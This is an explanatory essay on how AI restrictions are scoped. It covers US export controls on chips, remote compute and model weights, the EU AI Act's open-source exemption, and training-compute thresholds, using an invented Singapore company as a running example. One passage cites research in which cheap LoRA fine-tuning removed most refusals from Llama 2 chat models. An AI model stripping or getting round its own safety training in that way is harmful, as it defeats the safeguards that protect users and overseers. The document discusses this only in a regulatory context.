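# The scope of restrictions on AI: weights, compute, access and ownership

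## What a restriction on AI has to specify

Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are laws and regulations that limit who may obtain, build, use or own AI systems, or the equipment those systems need. The best-known are the export controls, aimed mainly at China, that the United States has built up since October 2022. Politicians usually state the aim of such rules in one sentence, such as "advanced AI may not go to country X." An actual rule has to be more specific, because advanced AI is a chain of physical and digital things, and "go to" means something different for each.

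Large AI models run on specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers, which supply the power, cooling and fast cabling the chips need to work as one machine. To train a model there, a developer runs software that feeds the model text or other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the output is good. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has that file, the code to run it and enough chips has a working copy of the model.

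Running a trained model for one user takes far less computing power than training it did, but serving millions of people still requires data centers. Most users never get a copy of the weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). A model available only in these ways is called closed. If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, and the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

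So the sentence about country X could mean any of these:

- Nobody may ship the chips to X.
- Nobody may rent computing power to customers from X, wherever the chips stand.
- Nobody may send the weights to X.
- Nobody may let people in X use the model through an app or an API.
- Nobody from X may own the chips, the model or the company that made it, even if all three stay abroad.

These rules overlap less than one might expect. A student in X with a laptop and a chatbot account is subject only to the fourth rule. A company from X that trains a model in a rented data center abroad is subject to the second but not the first. The scope of each rule also depends on whether "X" means a territory, its citizens, the companies headquartered there, or those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

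Politicians' real statements can be as imprecise as the invented sentence. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed it by saying that such chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But the new rule dealt with renting chips, and sales to Chinese companies already needed a license.

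### What, who, where and when

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a rule's legal scope into four parts: material scope (what the rule regulates), personal scope (whom it binds), territorial scope (where it applies) and temporal scope (when it applies).

The sentence about country X is unclear on all four. Its material scope is "advanced AI", which could mean chips, weights or a chatbot. It doesn't specify who must obey, so the chip maker, the owner of the data center, the developer and the customer can each assume that somebody else has to. "Country X" may or may not include a subsidiary in another country. The sentence also sets no date, which matters when rental arrangements are already running. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, had to address timing in its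 November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule gave data centers that were already serving the customers in question 90 days to obtain a license.

Schuett's paper covers only material scope, leaving out personal scope as a hard question that deserves its own paper. That is a large omission for rules aimed at a country, because their effect depends heavily on which companies count as that country's.

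A rule is over-inclusive when it restricts cases that its purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose covers. Suppose a ban on shipping fast chips to country X is meant to keep X's military from training advanced models. The ban is over-inclusive because it also stops X's weather service from buying the chips, and under-inclusive because it doesn't stop one of X's military contractors from renting the same chips in a third country. Both judgments depend on the ban's purpose. If the ban were meant to slow X's whole economy, stopping the weather service from buying chips would not make it over-inclusive.

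### Why "AI" is a poor word for the job

Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define what a rule regulates. The argument has four premises.

1. A rule should apply to "AI" only if its drafters can also define AI in a way that suits the law. The scope clause ("this regulation applies to AI") and the definition ("AI means ...") are separate pieces of text, and the first is worth no more than the second.
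2. A definition that suits the law meets six requirements. It is neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It is precise, people without expert knowledge can understand it, officials can apply it with the information they normally have, and it survives technical change. Schuett traces the first four to higher-ranking principles, such as proportionality in EU law and the US doctrine against statutes so vague that people must guess at their meaning. The last two are good legislative practice.
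3. Existing definitions fail the most important of these. Definitions based on achieving goals take in programs that play games, which need no regulation. They also leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal. Definitions based on human intelligence import a long dispute about what human intelligence is. Schuett gives existing definitions a clear pass only on flexibility.
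4. A better definition is unlikely to turn up. The word covers systems that predict protein structures and systems that fake videos, whose risks have little in common, so any definition faithful to the word will be too broad.

Schuett proposes that regulators start from the risk they want to reduce and define a rule's scope by the causes of that risk: how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do. The paper's example combines two of these in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that are built with supervised learning (training on labeled examples).

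One objection is that laws contain many vague terms and courts manage to apply them. Schuett replies that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. But some legal scholars think judges are the right people to solve it, and Schuett does not argue otherwise, which weakens the second reply. Another objection is that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which Schuett discusses in a revised version of the paper, did define AI. Schuett calls that definition an "empty shell", because the substance was in two annexes, one listing technical approaches and the other high-risk uses.

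The proposed replacement has a bigger problem. Schuett scores definitions by technique, by use and by capability against the same six requirements. All three fail on under-inclusion, and only definitions by use pass on over-inclusion. Combining them adds conditions that narrow the rule's reach, which can fix over-inclusion but never under-inclusion. The clearest gain is in precision. The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than Schuett's, that a precise term is better law than a vague one when both fit the purpose imperfectly. That is probably right for an export clerk who has to decide quickly about a shipment.

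Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but leave companies less certain of their duties. For developers of frontier AI (general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones), they recommend starting mostly with principles and close supervision. That advice assumes a regulator in regular contact with a few sophisticated companies, so it is poorly suited to a rule that every reseller of chips has to apply.

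### The renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official documents other than statutes. The change is close to a natural experiment on how much the word matters.

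*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines its new term by borrowing the definition of "artificial intelligence" from an existing federal statute. The statute defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, used the same wording in 2019, and Schuett's survey of definitions found it too broad. It covers even a spam filter. The new term is therefore as broad as the old one, but it is also misleading, because in the technology industry superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) concludes that the order changes federal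 vocabulary but does not change which technologies federal law covers, unless Congress amends the statutes.

BIS followed the order in its November rule. A footnote explains that "SI" replaces "AI", and the text refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI models". "AI" remains in some names. The rule lists an "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division" as the contact for technical questions, and it rescinds a January 2025 regulation still called the AI Diffusion Rule. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) referred to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", while Moolenaar's statement on the rule kept "AI chips".

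Whether BIS uses the term "AI" or "SI" does not affect which hardware the rule controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the covered items by their entries on the US control list: 3A090 (apart from a sub-entry for high-bandwidth memory), 4A090, and related items under other entries. An exporter has to find the right entry for a chip, so the same items would need licenses if BIS changed the word back.

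The rule explicitly exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, from its new license requirement for data centers. These systems make "recommendations" in the plainest sense of the statute, so they meet the official definition of Super Intelligence. BIS exempted them because they do not pose the same threat.

All this fits Schuett's remark about the empty shell rather well, but it fits the proposed remedy less well. A chip is an input, and Schuett's three categories cover only the techniques, uses and capabilities of AI systems. Inputs are easy to identify, but they are less directly connected to the harm, since the same chip can be used to train a weapons model or forecast the weather.

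The choice of term could still come to affect what a restriction covers. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to existing references to AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will keep "SI" for frontier language models that are near or at real superintelligence. California's governor has ordered state agencies to go on using "artificial intelligence". If Congress wrote Lieu's narrow sense into law while agencies kept the broad one, "SI" would cover different systems depending on who was using it.

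### Thresholds, exemptions and licenses

Reports about a new restriction often run its scope together with three other things. The November rule has all of them.

A threshold is a quantity below which a rule does not apply. Here the quantity is total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, which can be added up over the chips in a data center. The data-center requirement applies above a TPP of 12,000,000. Other laws base the threshold on the number of operations a developer used to train a model. A threshold narrows a rule's scope, but a regulator can change the number without rethinking what the rule regulates.

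An exemption removes a class of cases that the restriction would otherwise cover, such as the recommender systems. It can also depend on who is involved. The same rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but lifts it for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) in the United States, if the exporter files certain reports.

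Licensing policy is how the agency decides which license applications to approve. BIS will review applications under the data-center requirement case by case, but for other exports it has used a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban in practice. Of two rules with the same scope, one can therefore be a formality and the other an embargo, and an agency can switch between them without changing any definitions.

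Regulators often add requirements or exemptions because a restriction's original scope was too narrow or too broad. BIS says the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from using rented American computing power for models that could support military and intelligence work. Controls on chip shipments were too narrow for that purpose, so BIS added the data-center requirement. Because that requirement alone would have been too broad, BIS exempted the recommender systems.

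### The vocabulary of exports and cloud services

US export law breaks "go to" into several defined events. They are in the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. Flying a crate of chips from California to Kuala Lumpur is an export, and so is sending controlled software there over the internet. Offering software for download abroad also counts. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), letting someone abroad use software on a US server has historically not counted as an export, as long as that person cannot download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology.

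The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as when a Malaysian reseller sends its H100s on to Vietnam. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, even if the chips don't move. If a data center in Malaysia rents its machines to a local bank and later gives the same racks to a Chinese company, that change can require a license under the November rule, as Morrison Foerster explains.

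A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. The definition covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that machines execute. A Chinese citizen who reads controlled chip designs in a Texas office receives a deemed export. A conversation about the designs can be enough, since University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* counts oral exchanges as a form of release. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Holders of a US green card are not foreign persons under the rule.

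Whether one of these events needs a license depends first on the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code for its entry on the control list. ECCN 3A090, for example, covers advanced chips such as the H100. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Whether a license is needed also depends on the destination, the user and the use, so the same chip may go freely to one buyer and need a license for another. The most important list of destinations here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Macau is not in that group, but the November rule names it alongside the group, as earlier controls on advanced chips did.

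Cloud companies sell the use of computers in three main forms. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents the machines and installs its own software, as a developer does when it rents a thousand chips to train a model. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider runs the machines and the tools, and the customer brings its own program or data, for instance to adapt an existing model to its own documents. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished product, such as a chatbot in a browser. Access to a closed model through an API is usually classed as SaaS too. All three can run on the same chips, but they differ in what the customer controls, so a rule about renting machines might not apply to a chatbot.

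### One company, six jurisdictions

An invented example shows how these notions can differ. A parent company in Shenzhen, China, owns 60% of a company in Singapore. The Singapore company rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in an Australian-owned data center in Malaysia. It trains a model on them for 90 days, or 2.16 million chip-hours if the chips run continuously, and then publishes the weights for anyone to download. A US firm downloads the weights and hosts the model for American and European customers. The Singapore company's staff also use a US developer's closed model through its API.

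In this case, no chips enter China. The open model's weights are as available in Shenzhen as in Ohio. The closed model's weights never leave its developer, but it sends answers to Singapore every day. American and European customers deal with an American firm and may not know where their model came from.

Which of these facts matters depends on what the rule targets. The relevant country is Malaysia if the rule concerns the location of the hardware, Australia if it concerns the owner of the data center, Singapore if it concerns the customer's headquarters, and China if it concerns the customer's ultimate parent, provided that a 60% stake is enough to make a company the parent. A rule about who operates a service would apply to the US host, while a rule about a model's origin would require tracing the file back to Singapore and perhaps to Shenzhen. Small changes to the facts would also matter,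 such as the parent holding 40% instead of 60%, the chips being in Arizona, or the company keeping the weights to itself.

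## Restricting model weights

When the Singapore company finishes training, it has five things a government might want to restrict. Its engineers wrote the source code and can read it. The architecture sets which calculations the model performs and in what order, and developers often describe theirs in public papers. Other people wrote much of the training data and may own the copyright in it. Training produced the weights from that data. The outputs are the text or images the model generates for users.

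Weights don't fit well into existing legal categories. Nobody wrote them, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. The code needed to run them is usually easy to get, and the weights are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

### ECCN 4E091, clause by clause

The first US export control on model weights came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list. BIS chose weights because the rest of a model is easier to replace. A rival can often find the architecture in a paper or work it out, but producing an advanced model's weights takes thousands of chips and several months. Someone who holds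 the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who can only send it prompts, and copies could spread across the world after a single leak.

The entry covered the "parameters" (every value learned in training) of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used this threshold as a rough proxy for capability. It classed weights under computers (the 4 in the code) and as technology (the E), like chip designs and other know-how, rather than as software (D). Technology is subject to the deemed-export rule, but BIS waived that rule for employees of companies from the United States or 18 allies and partners. A Chinese citizen at a San Francisco laboratory could therefore handle the weights without a license, but a visiting engineer from a Beijing company would need one.

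An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the entry includes a method for counting them. Passing one piece of training data forward through a simple network takes two operations per weight. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes four. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

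The count includes all later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A company couldn't avoid the control by describing one long run as 9 × 10^25 operations of training followed by 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning. Collecting and selecting the data doesn't count.

The count sometimes included operations used for a different model. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too. Suppose a company trained a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations, mostly on unpublished outputs from a model with unpublished weights that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's total would have exceeded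 2 × 10^26, so the entry would have covered it. This rule was presumably meant for companies that copy a model by training on its outputs, but oddly, it did not apply to generated data that someone had published.

Most importantly, the entry excluded weights that their developer had "published", so the control applied only to closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks. For example, small research groups could use them to study safety, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them.

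A closed model built from a published one was also unrestricted if the extra training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a moving floor, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which looks like a slip, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26.) This allowance made no difference to a company building on Llama 3.1, because the company would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations before the total reached 10^26. The allowance would have mattered only for an open-weight model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

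The moving floor was the entry's most unusual feature. If a developer using the most efficient published methods would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks, the entry would cover only closed models trained with at least that many. The floor would rise as open-weight models improved, and it would not fall when researchers found more efficient ways to train. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a stronger one was freely available.

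But the clause doesn't quite match that reasoning, because the preamble compares how powerful two models are, while the entry compares how many operations were used to train them. A laboratory with secret, more efficient methods could use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that beat every open-weight model, and with the floor at 3 × 10^26 the entry would not have covered it. BIS gave secret methods of this kind as one reason for the closed models' lead.

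The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad using chips or servers under US export jurisdiction. BIS borrowed the wording from its rules on factories, so a data center in Malaysia, for example, counted as a "plant" and its servers as "major components". A note to this provision, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), kept the weights under control after fine-tuning or quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits), even if the fine-tuning was done on chips outside US jurisdiction.

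A covered file needed a license for every destination. BIS would presume approval for the 18 allies and partners and denial for everyone else. Companies from the United States and those 18 places could usually skip the license, and could keep weights in other countries, such as India, if the storage was secure enough. One security condition applied to any connection fast enough to carry the whole model out within six months. The facility had to restrict that connection to a closely reviewed API. Ordinary use of a model through an app or an API faced no new restrictions.

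BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, as it confirmed in the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded it. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The rescission removed 4E091, but, as Morrison Foerster notes, BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide reach over foreign-made advanced chips.

No entry on the control list now specifically covers model weights. More general export rules still apply to unpublished American weights, so a developer would need a license to send them to a Chinese military-intelligence agency, but probably not to sell them to an ordinary company in Shenzhen. The leading developers have strong commercial reasons not to sell the weights of their best models this way, so the removal of the security conditions may matter more in practice. An American developer can now store its best weights in an Indian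 data center without meeting those conditions.

### What counts as published or open

The "published" exclusion did not end with 4E091, because it comes from section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations and applies to technology and software generally. An item counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website, and the regulations then do not apply to it. To control open weights, BIS would have to write an exception to this section, as it has done for some encryption software.

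Whether weights count as published depends on whether recipients may pass copies on, so a price or a limit on use doesn't necessarily matter. The Llama 3.1 weights are probably published, because Meta's license lets almost anyone download and share them, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask Meta for a separate license. Weights are not published if only approved researchers can download them and those researchers promise not to share them.

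In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers on roughly those terms, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Section 734.7 does not expressly require that the owner do the publishing. If a leak counts as publication, a thief can end a control by uploading the file. Otherwise, everyone who downloads the file is handling a controlled item, perhaps without knowing it. The Diffusion Rule's security guidelines for data centers, as AGORA reproduces them, avoided the problem by exempting "intentional publication", but the 4E091 entry did not include the word "intentional".

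The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from two duties to write technical documentation. To qualify, a developer must make public the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and release the model under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission ruled out licenses that forbid commercial use or cap the number of users, so Llama 3.1's license does not qualify.

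The documentation exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The US Diffusion Rule, by contrast, exempted open-weight models however powerful they were. The largest version of Llama 3.1 counts as published under US export law, but its license and its training compute each disqualify it from the EU exemption.

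### When a changed model is still the same model

Developers usually modify the weights they download by fine-tuning them, compressing them or combining them with others, which may change every number in the file. A law that restricts a particular set of weights, or puts duties on whoever made it, therefore has to specify when a modified version counts as a new model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties for the modification, if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that, so the 2.16 million chip-hours used to train the Singapore company's model come to about 3.1 × 10^24 operations. The American host would therefore become a provider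 if it fine-tuned the model with more than about 10^24 operations. That is 720,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 30 days, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The result changes if the host can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk. The Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23. The same 1,000 chips would pass the lower threshold in about 23 hours, so whether the host has a provider's duties can depend on what the Singapore company chose to disclose.

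Compressed models are easy to classify under both approaches. A quantized model is a different file that behaves almost identically to the original, and quantizing takes little or no training. Under 4E091, the quantized model kept the original's training total, and under the EU's test, whoever compresses a model doesn't become a provider.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply to merged models. Developers can average the weights of two models that share an ancestor, which often combines their skills and requires almost no computing. Suppose a closed ancestor took 8 × 10^25 operations and two teams each fine-tune a copy with another 1.5 × 10^25, bringing each copy to 9.5 × 10^25, just below the old American threshold. 4E091 would have covered the merged model if all three training runs counted toward its total, which would then be 1.1 × 10^26, but not if only one line of descent counted.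 The entry had no clause on merging. Under the EU's test, whoever merges the models is unlikely ever to become a provider, however different the result.

Developers can also release part of a model. A common example is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior when added to it. Read literally, 4E091 covered an unpublished adapter for a controlled model, even though the adapter is useless alone, because the adapter's values came from training. If a developer published 90% of a model's weights and withheld the rest, the exclusion would most naturally apply only to the 90%. That seems right, since the public could not run the model.

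Both legal tests measure a change to a model by the computing it took, which is a poor guide to what the change does. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. Under either test that is almost no change, yet a regulator worried about misuse would probably care more about it than about a month of extra training on legal documents. An advantage of measuring computing is that a company can work out its own total before it starts. A test based on behavior would require someone to evaluate each modified model, and people create very large numbers of them.

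### Does exempting open weights defeat the purpose?

If 4E091 had gone into force, an American developer that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license to send the weights to an independent Brazilian hospital, and BIS would presumably have refused. Yet the developer could have posted them on a public website, where both the hospital and the Chinese military could download them. If the rule was meant to keep advanced models from the Chinese military, it would have blocked a transfer that posed little risk while still allowing the most harmful one.

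One reply is that developers won't give away a model worth billions of dollars just to avoid an export license, so in practice the best weights stay closed. That fairly described the American industry in January 2025, but it depends on developers' business plans, which the rule did nothing to keep from changing. The reply is also weaker for companies with other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad.

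The capability gap between open and closed models is a better defense. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A control on closed weights can therefore keep a given capability out of reach for about that long, and the moving floor would have lifted the control on most models once open ones had caught up. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to stage the spread of models, leaving time to study each generation and prepare defenses before the weights were everywhere. The exemption undermines that aim much less than it undermines a permanent denial. A few months can be valuable if, for example, software companies use them to fix flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to find, but that is a modest benefit for a worldwide licensing system.

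One argument against the exemption is that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. BIS said the government would keep monitoring open-weight models and consider what to do if the risks grew. But by the time anyone has evidence that a particular model is dangerous, people have already downloaded it, and a new rule can only affect later models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

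Restrictions are also much easier to enforce before a model's weights are released, because few companies can train a leading model and the government knows who they are. Once thousands of people have the file, stopping its spread is nearly hopeless. But an American rule on release would mostly bind American companies. The provision on foreign-made weights could in theory have covered a Chinese developer that trained on American chips, but it is hard to see how BIS would have made that developer ask permission before publishing its weights. If the best open-weight models are Chinese anyway, a rule that stopped only American releases would provide little protection and would reduce competition for the Chinese developers it was aimed at. This seems to me the most serious practical problem with ending the exemption.

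The remaining defense is constitutional, because requiring a license before someone may publish is a prior restraint, which American courts view with great suspicion. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999) a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a license requirement for posting the source code of an encryption program, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Neither decision protects code from all regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

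None of these cases involved weights, and weights are a weaker candidate for protection than source code. Programmers don't write weights, and they don't read them to learn one another's ideas. Weights resemble object code, on which the *Bernstein* panel expressly took no position. The government already relies on a similar distinction for encryption. Under a note in the control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in the Diffusion Rule, encryption software is controlled for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. But researchers do publish weights so that others can examine and test their work, and the Supreme Court has treated spreading information as speech even when it is plain commercial data.

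A court could reasonably rule either way. A narrow rule for models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, with clear criteria and quick review by a judge, would be more likely to survive than a general license requirement above some number of operations. The speech argument is much weaker for private transfers of closed weights, which don't address the public. This helps explain why BIS might treat open and closed weights differently, but it doesn't make doing so good security policy.

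In September 2026, Congress was considering one bill that could restrict open-weight models and another that would promote them. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If this power covers open-weight models, an order would be useful only before release, whereas a developer can switch off a closed model after an order arrives. The other bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of using Chinese ones, but would not ban Chinese models.

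### The Singapore company's weights

4E091 would not have covered the Singapore company's model, because the company published it. Even a closed version would have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training used 3.1 × 10^24, about 1/32 of that amount, and the company would have had to run its 1,000 chips for almost eight years to reach the threshold.

If the model had been above the threshold and closed, the company's location would hardly have mattered. It trained on H100s, so the weights would have been subject to US rules even though no American had worked on them. Sending them from Malaysia to the parent in Shenzhen would have required a license, which BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of denial. The parent could not have removed the restriction by fine-tuning the model on Chinese chips. Since November 2026 no entry covers that transfer, and the US can restrict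 the company only through the chips it rents.

The American host's position depends on the license. Under the EU's test, it can fine-tune the model quite heavily for its European customers without becoming a provider, as long as it knows how much computing was used to train the original. If the Singapore company allowed only non-commercial use, the weights could still count as published in the United States, but the company would lose the EU's open-source exemption, and the host would breach the license as soon as it served a paying customer.

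## Restricting chips and training compute

The threshold in 4E091 counted the operations a developer had used to train a model. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule measures how fast the chips in a data center can work. People call both "compute", although the first is a total and the second is a maximum rate. Other rules limit the speed of a single chip. A project can be well above one of these limits and far below another, and each limit puts duties on different people.

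### Chips, clusters and training runs

A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. It depends on the bit length, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each value, because chips process short values faster. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and half as many on 16-bit values. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI hardware and models.) US export law multiplies the two figures:

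TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 using its 8-bit figures, and the 16-bit figures give the same result. Where the results differ, the highest one counts, so a seller can't lower a chip's score by quoting its slowest mode. A TPP limit binds the companies that make, sell and ship chips. They can calculate the score from a data sheet without knowing how the buyer will use the chip.

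A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' scores. The Singapore company's 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, and 758 of them would exceed 12 million. A capacity limit mainly affects data center operators, who know how many chips they have but often don't know what their customers run on them.

The operations spent on a model also depend on time:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

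*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older chip rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the Singapore company's total of 3.1 × 10^24 operations assumes 16-bit values and 40% of peak speed. A limit on total training operations applies to developers because normally only they know exactly what a training run involved.

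| Quantity | The Singapore company | Limits in law | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | 15,832 TPP | 4,800 TPP (main US chip control) | Chip makers, exporters, resellers |
| Capacity of a cluster | 15.8 million TPP | 12 million TPP (US rule of November 2026) | Data center operators |
| Operations spent on one model | 3.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 (EU), 10^26 (California) | Developers |

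So the company's chips are more than three times as fast as the main chip limit allows, and its cluster is over the capacity limit. But training its model has used less than a third of the EU's compute threshold and about 3% of California's.

A developer can also pass the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations without anyone passing a hardware limit. A cluster just under 12 million TPP, built from chips too slow to need a license, would reach that threshold after about 386 days of 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed.

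Research projects can differ even more sharply on the two measures. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop various techniques that AI developers use. One of them is ZeRO, a method for spreading the memory that training needs over many chips. Its developers used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations per second, equal to about 50 H100s at 16-bit precision, but they needed it only briefly, so the total number of operations was negligible.

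### Limits on chips, and what China may buy

BIS's first chip limit, in October 2022, covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, which scores 4,992, met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and legally sold it in China.

A year later BIS dropped the connection speed criterion and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. The main control now covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have avoided the control by dividing an H100 into four smaller chips of 3,958 TPP each. The control covers these chips because each would still have the H100's density of about 19. A second tier covers some slower chips.

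Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the second tier began for a chip of its density. That was only 15% of the H100's TPP, but the H20 could move data between memory and processor faster than the H100, which largely determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model. BIS had restricted TPP, which matters most for training, so Nvidia could still build a chip that ran models well. The US government began to require licenses for the H20 in April 2025.

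Exporters can now apply to sell China much faster chips. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 TPP and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to show, among other things, that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country. The rule left faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 TPP, under a presumption of denial.

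The licensing policy for chips changed in January, but the scope of the control did not. An H200 for China still needs a license, as it did before.

### Training thresholds in the United States, the EU and California

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first American threshold for training compute. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The federal threshold in 4E091 is also gone.

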